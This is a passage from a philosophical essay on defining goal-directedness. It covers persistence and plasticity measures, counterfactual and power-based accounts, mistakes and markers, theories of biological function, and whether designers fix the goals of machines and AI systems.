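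The example is not enough to support Bedau's proposal. The organ has acquired a function, but the goal of staying upright belongs to the animal. A stag's antlers likewise have a function without having goals of their own. The proposal also has an odd result for the thermostat that a storm threw together in a scrapyard. While the scrapyard shed is empty, the device has no goal because its regulation benefits nobody. When somebody moves in and enjoys the warmth, it can acquire one, although it works exactly as before. Those who think that goals depend on a system's surroundings or history may accept this, but doing so means giving up the idea that plasticity and persistence could be enough for goal-directedness.

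### A low degree of goal-directedness

Tugby suggests a simpler response, that the marble is goal-directed but less so than a missile. McShea and Babcock also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The marble returns to the bottom only while it is in the bowl, whereas a homing missile can reach a moving target from a wide variety of starting points.

Nagel's worry about a word that applies to nearly everything is not serious if the degrees differ enough. "Hot" and "heavy" are useful words even though everything has some temperature and most things have some weight. There is also reason not to rely too heavily on our sense that the marble obviously has no goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel observed that people have changed their minds about such cases. Before Newton, many thought that falling bodies and rising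 smoke were heading for their natural places and so had goals. Nagel left open whether our present division between goal-directed and other systems has an objective basis.

Bedau's objection about faulty systems is harder to answer. A thermostat with a bent strip might hold a room at 26 °C although the dial is set to 20. If plasticity and persistence determine the goal, this thermostat's goal is 26 °C, and it is pursuing that goal perfectly well. As with the torpedo that turned on its own ship, this is the right answer for predicting what the device will do. But calling the thermostat faulty requires some other standard, such as what its maker meant it to do.

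The reply also assumes that one can rank the marble below the missile, and Nagel's ranges do not guarantee this. A boulder in a wide valley may roll back to the bottom from hundreds of metres away, while a small thermostat may correct for only a few degrees of cold. To say that the thermostat is more goal-directed, one has to weigh metres against degrees Celsius or count the kinds of disturbance each system can handle, and that count depends on how finely one divides the kinds.

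### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, tried to make the idea of degrees of goal-directedness precise enough to apply to real organisms. They postponed the search for a definition and developed two measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

Their measure of persistence is how much more often something moves towards its goal than it would by chance. If *m* of its *n* moves are towards the goal, and *r* is the proportion that would be towards the goal if it moved at random, then

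persistence = (*m*/*n* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

On an open line, half of all random moves are towards the goal, so *r* is 0.5. Something that makes 70 of 100 moves towards its goal has a persistence of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.4. Persistence is 0 for random movement and 1 for movement that is always towards the goal. *r* is different near a wall or in a corner because some moves are impossible, so Lee and McShea calculate persistence separately for regions where conditions are roughly the same.

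Lee and McShea also changed the meaning of plasticity. Nagel asked whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points. But in one or two dimensions, even something that wanders at random will eventually reach any given point if nothing keeps it away, so reaching a point is not enough to show that it is a goal. Lee and McShea instead ask how much longer the path becomes when the starting point is further away. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line, and define plasticity as 1 divided by the line's slope. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of distance adds two centimetres to the path, the plasticity is 0.5.

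Lee and McShea applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily from one end to the other. The bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction, but they swim for longer before tumbling when the concentration is rising. Every half-second, Lee and McShea noted whether each bacterium had moved up or down the channel. In one stretch, 14,510 of 27,803 moves (52.2 per cent) were towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of only 0.044. Most of the channel gave similar values. Because the bacteria make so many moves, this slight bias is enough to carry them up the channel.

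For comparison, one person searched 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving a finger from point to point on a 17 by 9 grid. On average, the searcher began to feel the warmth about four grid units from the source. Between three and four units away, 85 of 120 moves were towards the source, and persistence was 0.48. Persistence was significantly lower where the searcher was too far away to feel the heat. It was still above zero there, probably because the searcher could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back from them. These results support the claim that persistence is a matter of degree, since it varied with distance for the same person doing the same task.

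The plasticity scores were in the opposite order. The bacteria scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finishing line, and the person scored 0.18. Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so goal-directedness may be a composite, as intelligence may be. But they warn against comparing the bacterium with the human because the two experiments were so different, and this weakens the evidence for independence. For instance, the human searcher could move only along the grid lines, but the starting distance was measured in a straight line, so even a perfect search for a source three squares across and four up would take seven steps to cover a distance of five. Their better argument is a thought experiment about two people. One keeps edging towards a goal in tiny zigzags, which shows high persistence but low plasticity. The other mostly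 drifts about but occasionally heads straight for the goal, which shows low persistence but high plasticity.

Both measures require the researcher to know the goal already. To measure the bacteria's plasticity, Lee and McShea chose an arbitrary line across the channel and treated it as the goal. The bacteria scored 0.71, although nothing suggests that they were trying to reach that line rather than moving up the gradient. The calculation also used only the bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, so the measure ignores every failure. The score is probably too high as a result, since bacteria on long, winding paths were more likely to be left out.

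The measures also don't give the marble a low score. In a bowl of thick oil, a marble moves straight to the bottom and stops. Every move is towards the supposed goal and the path is as short as it can be, so the marble scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity. A stone falling to the ground gets the same scores. Lee and McShea can accept this because they state that no score by itself shows whether a system is goal-directed. But placing the marble or the stone near the bottom of a scale would require a different measure. A ledge would stop the stone, whereas a bacterium that met a similar obstacle would keep tumbling and setting off again until it got past. To register that difference, a measure would have to count the kinds of obstacle a system can overcome, as Braithwaite's range of conditions was meant to do.

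## What if the goal is never reached?

Plasticity means reaching a goal by different routes, and persistence means reaching it despite disturbances, so both depend on success. They can still cover a falcon that misses one pigeon, because falcons have caught many pigeons after similar chases. But suppose a new type of missile flies only once and misses because the target ship releases decoys, or a missile's steering overcorrects so badly that it swings past every target it is ever aimed at. Neither missile has ever hit a target, yet it seems right to say that each had the goal of hitting one.

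In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) calls this the problem of failure. The philosopher Lowell Nissen complained that definitions like Braithwaite's are "trial and success" theories, which ignore the large amount of behaviour directed towards goals that are never reached.

The hardest cases are searches for things that don't exist. Roderick Chisholm's *Intentional Inexistence* gives the example of Diogenes looking for an honest man, which he could do even if there were none. Scientists might likewise spend years looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist. No route leads to such an element, so the search can't be plastic with respect to finding it. Requiring negative feedback raises Taylor's question about missing goals again, since a missing target can't send signals. One could instead say that an inner representation of the target guides the system, but then the definition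 would no longer be behavioural.

### The cat at the mousehole

The obvious response is to stop requiring success, but the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who considered this change on Braithwaite's behalf, found that it led to another difficulty. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits with its being after a mouse, but also with its being after a bird. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". It is a form of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several rival goals equally well. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who has probably cried at night while both parents slept through it. The goal of the crying could have been milk, play or a cuddle.

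If behaviour alone determines what the cat's goal is, and its behaviour fits two goals equally well, then there is no fact about which goal it has. Someone who defines goals by behaviour therefore can't reply that the cat has one definite goal and we just can't tell which. Appealing to the cat's intentions would settle the matter, but the definition was supposed to do without intentions so that it could cover missiles and tadpoles as well.

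### What the cat would have done

A behavioural definition can also draw on possible behaviour. Even if no mouse appears, there may be a fact about what the cat would have done if one had. Philosophers call a statement of this kind a counterfactual. Sommerhoff had already used counterfactuals to define directive correlation, and Andrew Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that they were the natural remedy for the problem of failure. Applied to the cat, the definition that Tugby considers amounts to this:

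The cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse by persistent means had one come out of the hole.

"By persistent means" requires the cat to adjust to what the mouse does, for instance by chasing it if it runs. The condition after "if and only if" doesn't mention a goal or an intention, and a cat at an empty hole can meet it.

The wording still requires success, though only in an imagined situation. A clumsy old cat fails the test because it would let the mouse get away, yet it may be waiting for a mouse just as much as a good hunter is. Requiring only that the cat would have chased the mouse brings the goal back in, because to chase something is, roughly, to run after it in order to catch it. A neutral description, such as "would have moved in whatever direction shortened the distance", also fits a kitten that only wants to play.

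Philosophers have tried to define dispositions, such as fragility, in the same way. On the simplest version, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby shows that definitions of goal-directedness and of dispositions face matching counterexamples, and that some of those about goals appeared at least a decade before their better-known counterparts about dispositions.

### When the test changes the goal

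The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine, which he called an "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, pointed out that the machine could be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker.

The same problem arises for a cat trying to catch a mouse. Suppose that, just as a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would forget the mouse, so the definition implies that it was never trying to catch one. Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opened and decide to stay in. Nissen had published a similar case in 1981, about a person who wants to unlock a door but would give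 up when they found that the lock looked intimidating.

A defender of the definition might insist that the cat's real goal was to catch a mouse *unless salmon turned up*. Lewis answered a similar reply about fragility with a story about a sorcerer who resolves to make a certain glass unbreakable if anyone ever strikes it. The glass is still fragile, because it is exactly like the others from its production line, and they are fragile. By the same reasoning, if two cats are exactly alike and one is after a mouse, so is the other, even if its owner is standing by with salmon. This assumes that a cat's goal depends only on the cat. Those who think that goals depend partly on a system's surroundings may disagree, but it seems strange for the cat's present goal to depend on an owner's plan that has not yet affected anything.

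Lewis's own solution was to add a condition. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass together cause it to break. The sorcerer's spell works by removing that property, so we should ask what would happen if someone struck the glass *and it kept the property*. Tugby adapts this to the cat. The cat's crouching at a given moment is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared then and had the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough. The salmon is no longer a counterexample because it works by changing the cat's psychology.

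It is hard to say which properties the cat must keep. If one of them is its desire for a mouse, the definition is circular. In his account of dispositions, Lewis avoided naming the property by requiring only that there be *some* property that would produce the response. That requirement is too weak for the cat, which presumably also has some property that would make it go for a bird if one landed nearby. Its crouching would then count as directed towards catching a bird. The amended definition also isn't purely behavioural, since it refers to properties inside the cat.

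### When something outside gets in the way

Some interference leaves the system itself unchanged. In the philosopher Alexander Bird's example, a pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction when it reaches critical mass. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without altering the uranium's disposition. Bird called things like these rods antidotes. Tugby imagines a similar case in which a bird of prey is disoriented by the unusual shadows its prey cast, which spoil its attacks. The bird keeps all the properties that normally make it a successful hunter, but it would not catch its prey.

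The missile that missed because of decoys is another such case. Decoys don't alter its steering mechanism. If every ship within range would release them, it is false that the missile would have hit a ship had its steering mechanism stayed intact. So even with Lewis's condition, the counterfactual definition fails in a case it was meant to handle.

Woodfield suggested a more general condition, that the behaviour would have led to the outcome if certain obstacles had been absent. He was working out what someone like Braithwaite could say, not defending the theory himself. Tugby explains that it is difficult to say what counts as an obstacle. Nobody could list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If an obstacle is instead *anything* that would prevent the outcome, the condition becomes trivial, because everything leads to a given outcome unless something prevents it. Far too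 many things would then count as goals. A stone at the bottom of a cliff would be directed towards the Moon, because it would get there if nothing prevented it, and gravity and the stone's lack of an engine would both count as obstacles.

Another option is to require that the cat would catch the mouse in ideal conditions. But "ideal" here means that nothing changes or frustrates the cat's goal, so Tugby suspects that this is circular too. An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by stating limits in advance, such as the range of outdoor temperatures in which a heater can work, but nobody has a comparable specification for a cat.

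### The bird that only wounds

A counterfactual can also be true for the wrong reason. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck. The dish isn't fragile, but it would still break if struck, because someone nearby hates the noise so much that he would come and tear it apart.

Douglas Ehring's 1984 example has a similar structure. A bird of prey systematically misses its target in a way that usually wounds its prey instead of killing it. Since the bird would persistently wound whatever it attacked, the counterfactual definition implies that its goal is to wound, even though it is trying to kill.

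This objection is weaker than it looks, because Ehring stipulates that the bird is trying to kill. If the bird attacks again whenever the prey is still moving, and stops once the prey is dead, its behaviour does distinguish killing from wounding. If it always loses interest after inflicting a wound, and no change of circumstances would lead it to kill the prey, its behaviour gives us no reason to think that it is trying to kill. Someone who still thinks so must appeal to something else, such as what the bird's brain is doing or what its ancestors' attacks achieved. The example shows that the simple definition is based on too little behaviour, but not that every behavioural definition must get the case wrong.

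Scheffler's cat presents a similar difficulty, because it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. The reasoning that made a mouse its goal would also imply that it is crouching at the mousehole to get cream. But the cat would probably leave if the smell of mice faded from the hole, whereas removing all the cream from the house would make no difference. This suggests a stricter test, on which behaviour is directed towards an outcome only if it depends on signs that the outcome is available and would tend to bring it about. The second condition is needed because a rabbit may freeze when it smells a fox, but freezing wouldn't lead to its catching the fox.

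The stricter test rules out the cream and probably the bird. But we still can't use it to tell whether the cat is after a mouse or any small animal that smells like one. It also doesn't address salmon or decoys, which interfere with what happens after the mouse or ship appears.

### Is it enough to succeed in some proportion of cases?

All these definitions depend on what would happen in a single imagined situation, so one case of interference is enough to refute them. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argued that we should instead define dispositions by what would happen across many situations. On their view, a glass is disposed to break when dropped if and only if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which someone drops it. They imagined a sturdy concrete block that would shatter only if it landed on one particular corner,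 at just the right angle and force. The block isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every fall.

Suppose a mouse could come out of the hole in 100 equally likely ways, and the cat would catch it in 40, lose it in 55, and turn to salmon in 5. If 40 per cent is enough, the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse, and the 5 cases where it turns to salmon hardly matter. The proposal also fits the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since a cat that would succeed in 60 cases would count as more goal-directed than one that would succeed in 40.

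Proportions are less helpful when most attempts fail. If Ehring's bird would wound its prey in 90 cases out of 100 and kill it in 5, the proportions suggest that wounding is the goal. We could call 5 per cent a suitable proportion for something as difficult as killing only if we already knew that the bird was trying to kill. Similarly, whether the missile succeeds in enough cases depends on whether we count only ships with decoys or all possible ships. For an element that doesn't exist, the proportion of successes is always zero.

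Another problem is what to count as a case. Barbara Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), considers a glass that has a 1 per cent chance of surviving a fall, whatever the circumstances. If a case is a *kind* of fall, there may be no case in which the glass would definitely break, yet it is surely fragile. Vetter solves this by making each case completely specific, so that it includes the whole history of a possible world, before and after the fall. The glass then breaks in about 99 per cent of cases.

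On this reading, each individual counterfactual becomes trivial, because the description of a case already includes whether the glass breaks. What matters is the proportion of cases in which the outcome occurs. But a mouse could come out of a hole in infinitely many fully specified ways, and the proportion in which the cat succeeds depends on how much weight each gets. For ordinary hunting, one could set the weights by how often the different circumstances actually occur. That would deal reasonably with occasional failures, but not with systematic ones.

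### Are goals irreducible powers?

Tugby thinks that these attempts get the order of explanation backwards. The counterfactuals about the cat are true because it has a goal. He proposes that goal-directedness is a *power*, a real property that is directed towards an outcome by its nature and can't be defined in terms of anything else. A lump of salt has the power to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. In the same way, a missile can have the power to reach a target that it never hits.

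Tugby draws on Nick Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions*, which argues that anything with a disposition, even an electron, is in a state directed at a certain outcome, whether or not the outcome ever occurs. To avoid giving electrons goals, Tugby suggests that only the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems are goal-directed. On this account, Ehring's bird has the power to kill its prey if it has the right anatomy and psychology, even though something keeps interfering.

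Kroll also holds that a process directed at some end would bring about that end if it continued without interruption. This sounds like Woodfield's condition about obstacles, which turned out to be either trivial or circular. Kroll can accept the circularity because he isn't trying to define directedness. For the same reason, though, we can't use his principle to find out what a process is directed at unless we can already tell whether the process was interrupted or finished naturally.

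Powers might explain the counterfactuals, or they might just be another name for them. Tugby argues that something about the cat or the world must make it true that the cat would catch a mouse, and that those who reject irreducible goals have trouble saying what. For a thermostat, the answer seems to be the metal strip and the wiring, which together with the laws of nature determine what it would do at any temperature. But these also determine how soon its switch would wear out, and we can't tell from them that warming the room is its goal and wearing out the switch is not. If we could tell this from the thermostat's powers, then powers would explain something that a description of the parts leaves out.

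They probably cannot. The cat has the power to catch mice, but also to catch birds and drink cream. Tugby discusses a similar case, a doctor who could either heal or murder a patient. He answers that a benevolent doctor has an immediate power only to heal, and would need to change radically to gain an immediate power to murder. This answer works because we know what the doctor wants. The cat would go for a bird or a bowl of cream right now, without any such change. To tell which power it is exercising when it crouches, we would have to know what the crouching is for, which was the original question.

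Tugby acknowledges that some philosophers also find a basic notion of directedness no easier to understand than the dispositions it is supposed to explain. David Armstrong found it puzzling that an object could point to something that doesn't exist. Tugby replies that a power is directed towards a *type* of outcome, such as dissolving, and that types exist even if nothing ever instantiates them. This lets him include some impossible goals. Ehring described a man trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, and that type of event may exist even though the laws of physics rule it out. But Tugby doubts that there are types for logical impossibilities. The goal of proving a false mathematical conjecture may therefore need a different account, so the theory might not cover every goal.

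### Can mistakes reveal a goal?

Another approach treats failure as a sign of goal-directedness. A falcon can make a mistake by turning too late, but a stone that stops on a ledge hasn't made one. Barandiaran and Rama argue that explaining something by its goals presupposes that it could fail to achieve them. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that all goal-directed activities have *normativity* in common, meaning that they can go well or badly. They apply this to living things and their parts, without requiring consciousness or intentions.

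Their main example is blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss. Clotting begins when cell fragments called platelets become active. Platelets detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker* for injury. Markers make quick action possible. For example, an animal stops eating partly because its stomach is stretched. If it waited for the nutrients to reach its tissues, which takes hours, it would grossly overeat.

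Markers also make mistakes possible. The same amino acid sequence can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an artery where there is no injury. A clot may then form and block the artery. Other species can exploit markers, as when a Venus flytrap attracts flies with an odour like that of food.

This helps with an objection to Nagel that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system persistently attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel's theory seems to imply that the immune system's goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues answer that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents. It attacks the wrong cells because some of the body's cells carry markers that it can't distinguish from those of an infection. Many people would find this a more natural description than Nagel's.

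It is less clear whether the proposal is behavioural. Hill and colleagues contrast it with "behaviorist" accounts based on plasticity and persistence. Yet they refuse to define goal-directedness by an inner mechanism, such as Mayr's program or a state resembling a belief, because they want to leave biologists free to discover the mechanisms. They think biologists can observe mistakes and test for them. Their definition comes close to being behavioural if that just means leaving the mechanism open.

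But a mistake is a departure from some standard, and we can't find that standard by watching platelets. Platelets respond to the amino acid sequence both in a wound and on a fatty deposit. If their goal were to form clots wherever the sequence appears, a clot that blocks an artery would be a success. Hill and colleagues accept that a purely physical description of two markers wouldn't show which one it is correct to respond to. They also define a marker partly by the goal it helps the organism achieve, so using that definition to define goals would be circular.

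The standard may sometimes be inside the animal. A bird building a nest can't know whether the nest will protect its chicks, so Hill and colleagues argue that it must build to an internal standard. They cite research on young male zebra finches, which learn a song by imitating their fathers and practise it thousands of times. Certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt is closer to the father's song. This is good evidence that the finch's brain evaluates the attempts, but it comes from recording neurons as well as listening to the bird.

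Platelets contain no such standard, so the standard for clotting must come from elsewhere. It might come from the effects on the whole animal, since a clot that seals a wound may save the animal's life and a clot that blocks an artery may kill it. These effects are observable, so a behavioural definition might be broadened to include them. It would still have to explain why effects on survival set the standard, when platelets have many other effects. The usual answer is that stopping blood loss is the function of clotting.

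## Can goals be derived from functions?

A clot that blocks an artery counts as a mistake if the function of clotting is to stop blood loss. Similarly, if a bird's attacks have the function of killing prey, perhaps its goal is to kill, even if it only ever wounds. But functions can help define goals only if we can define functions without mentioning goals. Philosophers have three main theories of function. Under all three, the heart is for pumping blood, but for different reasons.

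### What makes pumping the heart's function?

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits a 1973 article by Larry Wright with decisively reorienting the debate. According to Wright's formula, which Tugby quotes, the function of X is Z when

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping is a result of having a heart. Hearts also make a throbbing sound, but that isn't why animals have them.

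The formula is too loose. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) recalls Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak fits the formula, but poisoning people is hardly its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tightened the formula by defining a trait's function as its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier traits of the same type. The leak has no function on their theory because it does not descend from earlier leaks that selection favoured.

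This theory explains how a thing can have a function that it can't perform. *The strangeness of functions* gives the example of a stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose but still has the function of digesting food. A diseased heart and a wooden spoon both fail to pump blood, but only the heart is faulty, because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping.

Justin Garson has extended the theory to selection within a single lifetime. For example, a developing brain makes more connections between nerve cells than it keeps, and the ones it loses are mostly those whose signals don't coincide with the others'. On Garson's view, a surviving connection can have a function even though it is not a copy of an earlier one.

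Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, objected that earlier accounts rested on assumptions that nobody had systematically defended, and denied in particular that a function has to explain why its bearer is there. On this second theory, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart's pumping contributes to the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. But if a doctor wanted to explain how the body produces sounds that reveal disease, the heart's contribution would be its throbbing.

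We could rule out the throbbing by saying that the circulatory system's function is to carry oxygen, not to make sounds, but then we would need to explain that function by the function of something larger, and so on. Cummins ended this regress by letting the investigator's interests determine which capacity matters. Tugby reports that critics reply that hearts would have had the same function even if nobody had ever taken an interest in them.

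According to the third theory, which Nagel and Boorse defended, a function is a contribution to a goal. Boorse held, roughly, that X performs the function Z in a system at a given time if X is then doing Z and this is helping to bring about a goal of the system. If an animal's goal is to survive and reproduce, its heart performs a function by pumping. The definition also covers lucky accidents, such as a pocketbook stopping a bullet and saving a soldier. Boorse therefore distinguished performing a function once from *having* a function, which requires the contribution to be typical.

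On Boorse's theory, if most people came to wear glasses, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose. Neander considered this a mistake, but Boorse accepted it. Boorse also had to decide over what period a contribution must be typical. If the whole earth went dark for two days, hardly anyone's eyes would help them see, but seeing would still be a function of eyes. Boorse therefore counted what eyes have done over a longer past period, so even this theory needs some history to explain malfunction.

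Tugby prefers the goal theory because it covers functions that selection did not produce and, unlike the causal-role theory, doesn't make functions depend on our interests. But we can't use it to derive goals from functions. If pumping is a function because it contributes to the animal's goal of surviving, we can't then say that survival is the goal because the animal's parts have the function of promoting it. Nagel avoided this circle by defining goals first, in terms of plasticity and persistence, but that definition has the problems with marbles and failed pursuits described earlier.

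The causal-role theory isn't circular in this way, but it would make a system's goals depend on what the investigator wanted to explain. If an engineer were studying how thermostats fail, wearing out the switch could count as a thermostat's goal. The selected-effects theory is therefore the best remaining option for anyone who wants functions to determine goals.

### Is a behaviour's goal its selected function?

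The proposal defines the goal of a behaviour as the effect for which selection favoured earlier behaviour of that kind. Okasha notes that this sounds plausible, since saying that a bird's dance has the function of attracting a mate seems to mean practically the same as saying that it has that goal. The proposal would have to be limited to behaviours and processes, because a stag's antlers have a function but no goal.

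With that limit, the proposal handles the cases that caused problems for behavioural definitions well. It excludes stones and marbles, because selection never favoured their rolling. It includes a salmon whose home stream has dried up, because earlier salmon reached theirs and bred. If a cat's ancestors survived partly by catching mice at mouseholes, a cat crouching at an empty hole can be after a mouse rather than a bowl of cream. The definition also doesn't use the word "goal" or a synonym.

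The proposal is less successful at picking out a single goal. Hunting helped a falcon's ancestors to catch birds, which helped them to eat, survive and breed. Selection favoured hunting for all of these effects, and Okasha thinks it is partly a matter of convention which one we call "the" function. So the proposal implies that the falcon isn't hunting in order to tire its wings, but it doesn't determine whether the falcon's goal is a catch or a meal.

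Wright himself thought that a behaviour's function could differ from its goal. His example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they move so as to keep the brightness around them roughly constant, and Wright took this to be their goal. But he said the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

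Okasha agrees that the plankton respond mainly to light, but points out that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the movement helps them avoid predators. Okasha still accepts Wright's conclusion, since a behaviour may respond to one thing while selection favours it because of something else that usually occurs with that thing.

The correction may weaken the example, however. If the predators hunt by sight, staying in dim water protects the plankton, so selection favoured keeping the light dim as well as avoiding predators. Under Okasha's own argument about chains of effects, we could then call either one the function. Wright's point is clearer if we suppose the predators hunt by smell and stay near the surface during the day. The plankton would then use light as a cue for when to go down, but dim light wouldn't protect them.

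Suppose someone puts these plankton in a tank with no predators and shines a lamp on them. They swim down. A defender of the proposal can say that they are trying to avoid predators and have made a mistake, just as platelets do when they form a clot where there is no wound. This description is reasonable, but it doesn't help us predict where the plankton will go. If the lamp were at the bottom of the tank and the predators at the top, we would need to know that the plankton respond to light, and knowing what the movement is for would mislead us.

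A further problem is that goals belong to whole animals, whereas functions often belong to traits. Okasha imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread because all the surviving pups would carry it. The killing would have a selected function, but it would work against the mouse's supposed goal of leaving as many surviving offspring as possible.

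A liver fluke is a parasite that needs to get into a sheep. Every evening, an ant infected by the fluke climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing benefits the fluke, so it would be odd to call being eaten the ant's goal.

Okasha uses these cases to argue that biologists can treat an organism as if it were an agent with a goal only when its traits have what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that the traits evolved because they all contribute to the same overall end. Most organisms come close to this, because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes. But the requirement means that we can't infer an animal's goal from the function of one behaviour alone. We also have to know how that function fits with the others.

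### A falcon with no ancestors

Philosophers who base functions on history must deal with "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Suppose a replica of a falcon formed this way. It sees a pigeon, chases it and turns whenever the pigeon swerves. Yet it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so its wings have no function on the selected-effects theory, and its chase has no goal on the present proposal.

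Butlin accepts the corresponding verdict that the human replica would not immediately be an agent. Supporters of selected effects also accept that functions depend on history. This seems tolerable. If the falcon replica had one short wing, there might be no fact about whether the wing was defective or just different. Dependence on history is much harder to accept for goals, because we would predict and explain the replica's turns in the same way as any other falcon's.

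Garson's extension of the theory is a partial reply. Once the replica had caught a few pigeons and learned from its successes, its habits would have a history of their own, and so could have functions. But then its hunting would gradually acquire a goal even if the way it hunted did not visibly change.

Real traits can also lack the right history. Sea turtles use their flippers to dig holes for their eggs, although flippers may not have evolved for digging, and Tugby takes this as a sign that selection does not produce all functions. The example is less of a problem for an account of goals, because even if selection didn't favour flippers for digging, it could have favoured the digging itself, since turtles that buried their eggs presumably left more young. A useful behaviour that first appears through a mutation is a harder case, because it has no history of selection.

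### Are functions causes or effects?

In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) argue that the selected-effects theory gets the order of explanation wrong. A heart has to pump blood before selection can favour it for pumping. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through to the next generation and stops others, but does none of the physical work of keeping an animal alive. The filter also needs a surplus of variants to act on, and organisms do the work of producing it.

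Some of their objections apply only to what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which count any reliably inherited trait as functional. Heart muscle is red, and animals inherit its colour as reliably as its ability to pump, so a bare theory can't explain why only the pumping is a function. Other versions can, because they define the heart's function as what selection favoured it for. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, whereas the colour of their hearts made no difference.

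The objection about work is meant to apply to every version of the theory, including Garson's. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that the theory leads to a regress, because it makes a heart's function depend on what earlier hearts did. If those hearts' pumping was functional only because of still earlier hearts, we never reach the source of the function.

A supporter of the selected effects theory can reply that earlier hearts only need to have pumped blood and been favoured as a result, whether or not they had functions. The first heart could have pumped usefully without yet having the function of pumping, so the regress ends there. Garson accepts this consequence, holding that nothing in biology has a function until it has been through a few rounds of selection. The supporter can also agree that animals, rather than selection, do the work of pumping blood. The history of selection determines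 which effects of that work are functions.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argue that benefit comes before selection. Selection favoured hearts because pumping already benefited the animals that had them, so it seems more sensible to say that the benefit makes pumping a function and selection merely preserves it. One reply is that some benefits are luck. A pocketbook that stops a bullet benefits the soldier, but stopping bullets isn't what pocketbooks are for, and a history of selection is one way to distinguish functions from lucky benefits.

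These replies defend functions fairly well, but they don't help much with goals. García-Valdecasas and Deacon repeat an older complaint that selected functions are *epiphenomenal*, meaning they have no effects of their own. A defender can concede that a heart's past doesn't make it beat. But we cite a falcon's goal to explain why it turned left just now. Its ancestry explains why it has eyes, wings and a nervous system that work this way, and these would produce the same turn in the replica, which has no ancestry.

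García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead define a function by the work an organism does at each moment to counter its own decay, such as replacing the heat it loses. This makes functions causes in the present, but ties them to self-maintenance, which ordinary machines don't do.

### Does the designer decide?

Machines usually get their functions from the people who make them. Tugby points out that Wright's formula covers chairs, since people make certain kinds of chair partly because they are comfortable to sit on. If functions determine goals, a machine's goal might be whatever its designer made it to do.

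Popa defends a view of this kind in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. One example is a program that monitors people's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it in advance, and it may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. This caution makes sense given the aim of encouraging people to seek help, which the designers chose. Popa says that any goals an AI system sets for itself are sub-goals of the goals people have given it.

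Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility, and tracing a program's goals to its designers is a sensible way to decide who should answer for its failures. But a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is now. If a father sends his daughter out for milk, the errand is his idea, but getting milk becomes her goal too. A machine's behaviour can also depart altogether from its designer's purpose, as with the torpedo that turns back towards the ship that fired it.

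Many machines also have several designers with different purposes. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, addresses this with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of a principle within it, whereas a wooden bed has no such principle *as a bed*. The bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose, to be slept on, comes from the people who make and use it.

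Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact made out of other artefacts. Hardware is the material for computing infrastructure, the infrastructure is the material for a trained model, and the model is the material for a service that a company offers to the public. People impose ends at each level. The training objective may differ from the company's objective in offering the service, and both may differ from what a particular user wants. These ends can agree, conflict or partly overlap, so the whole system has no single imposed end.

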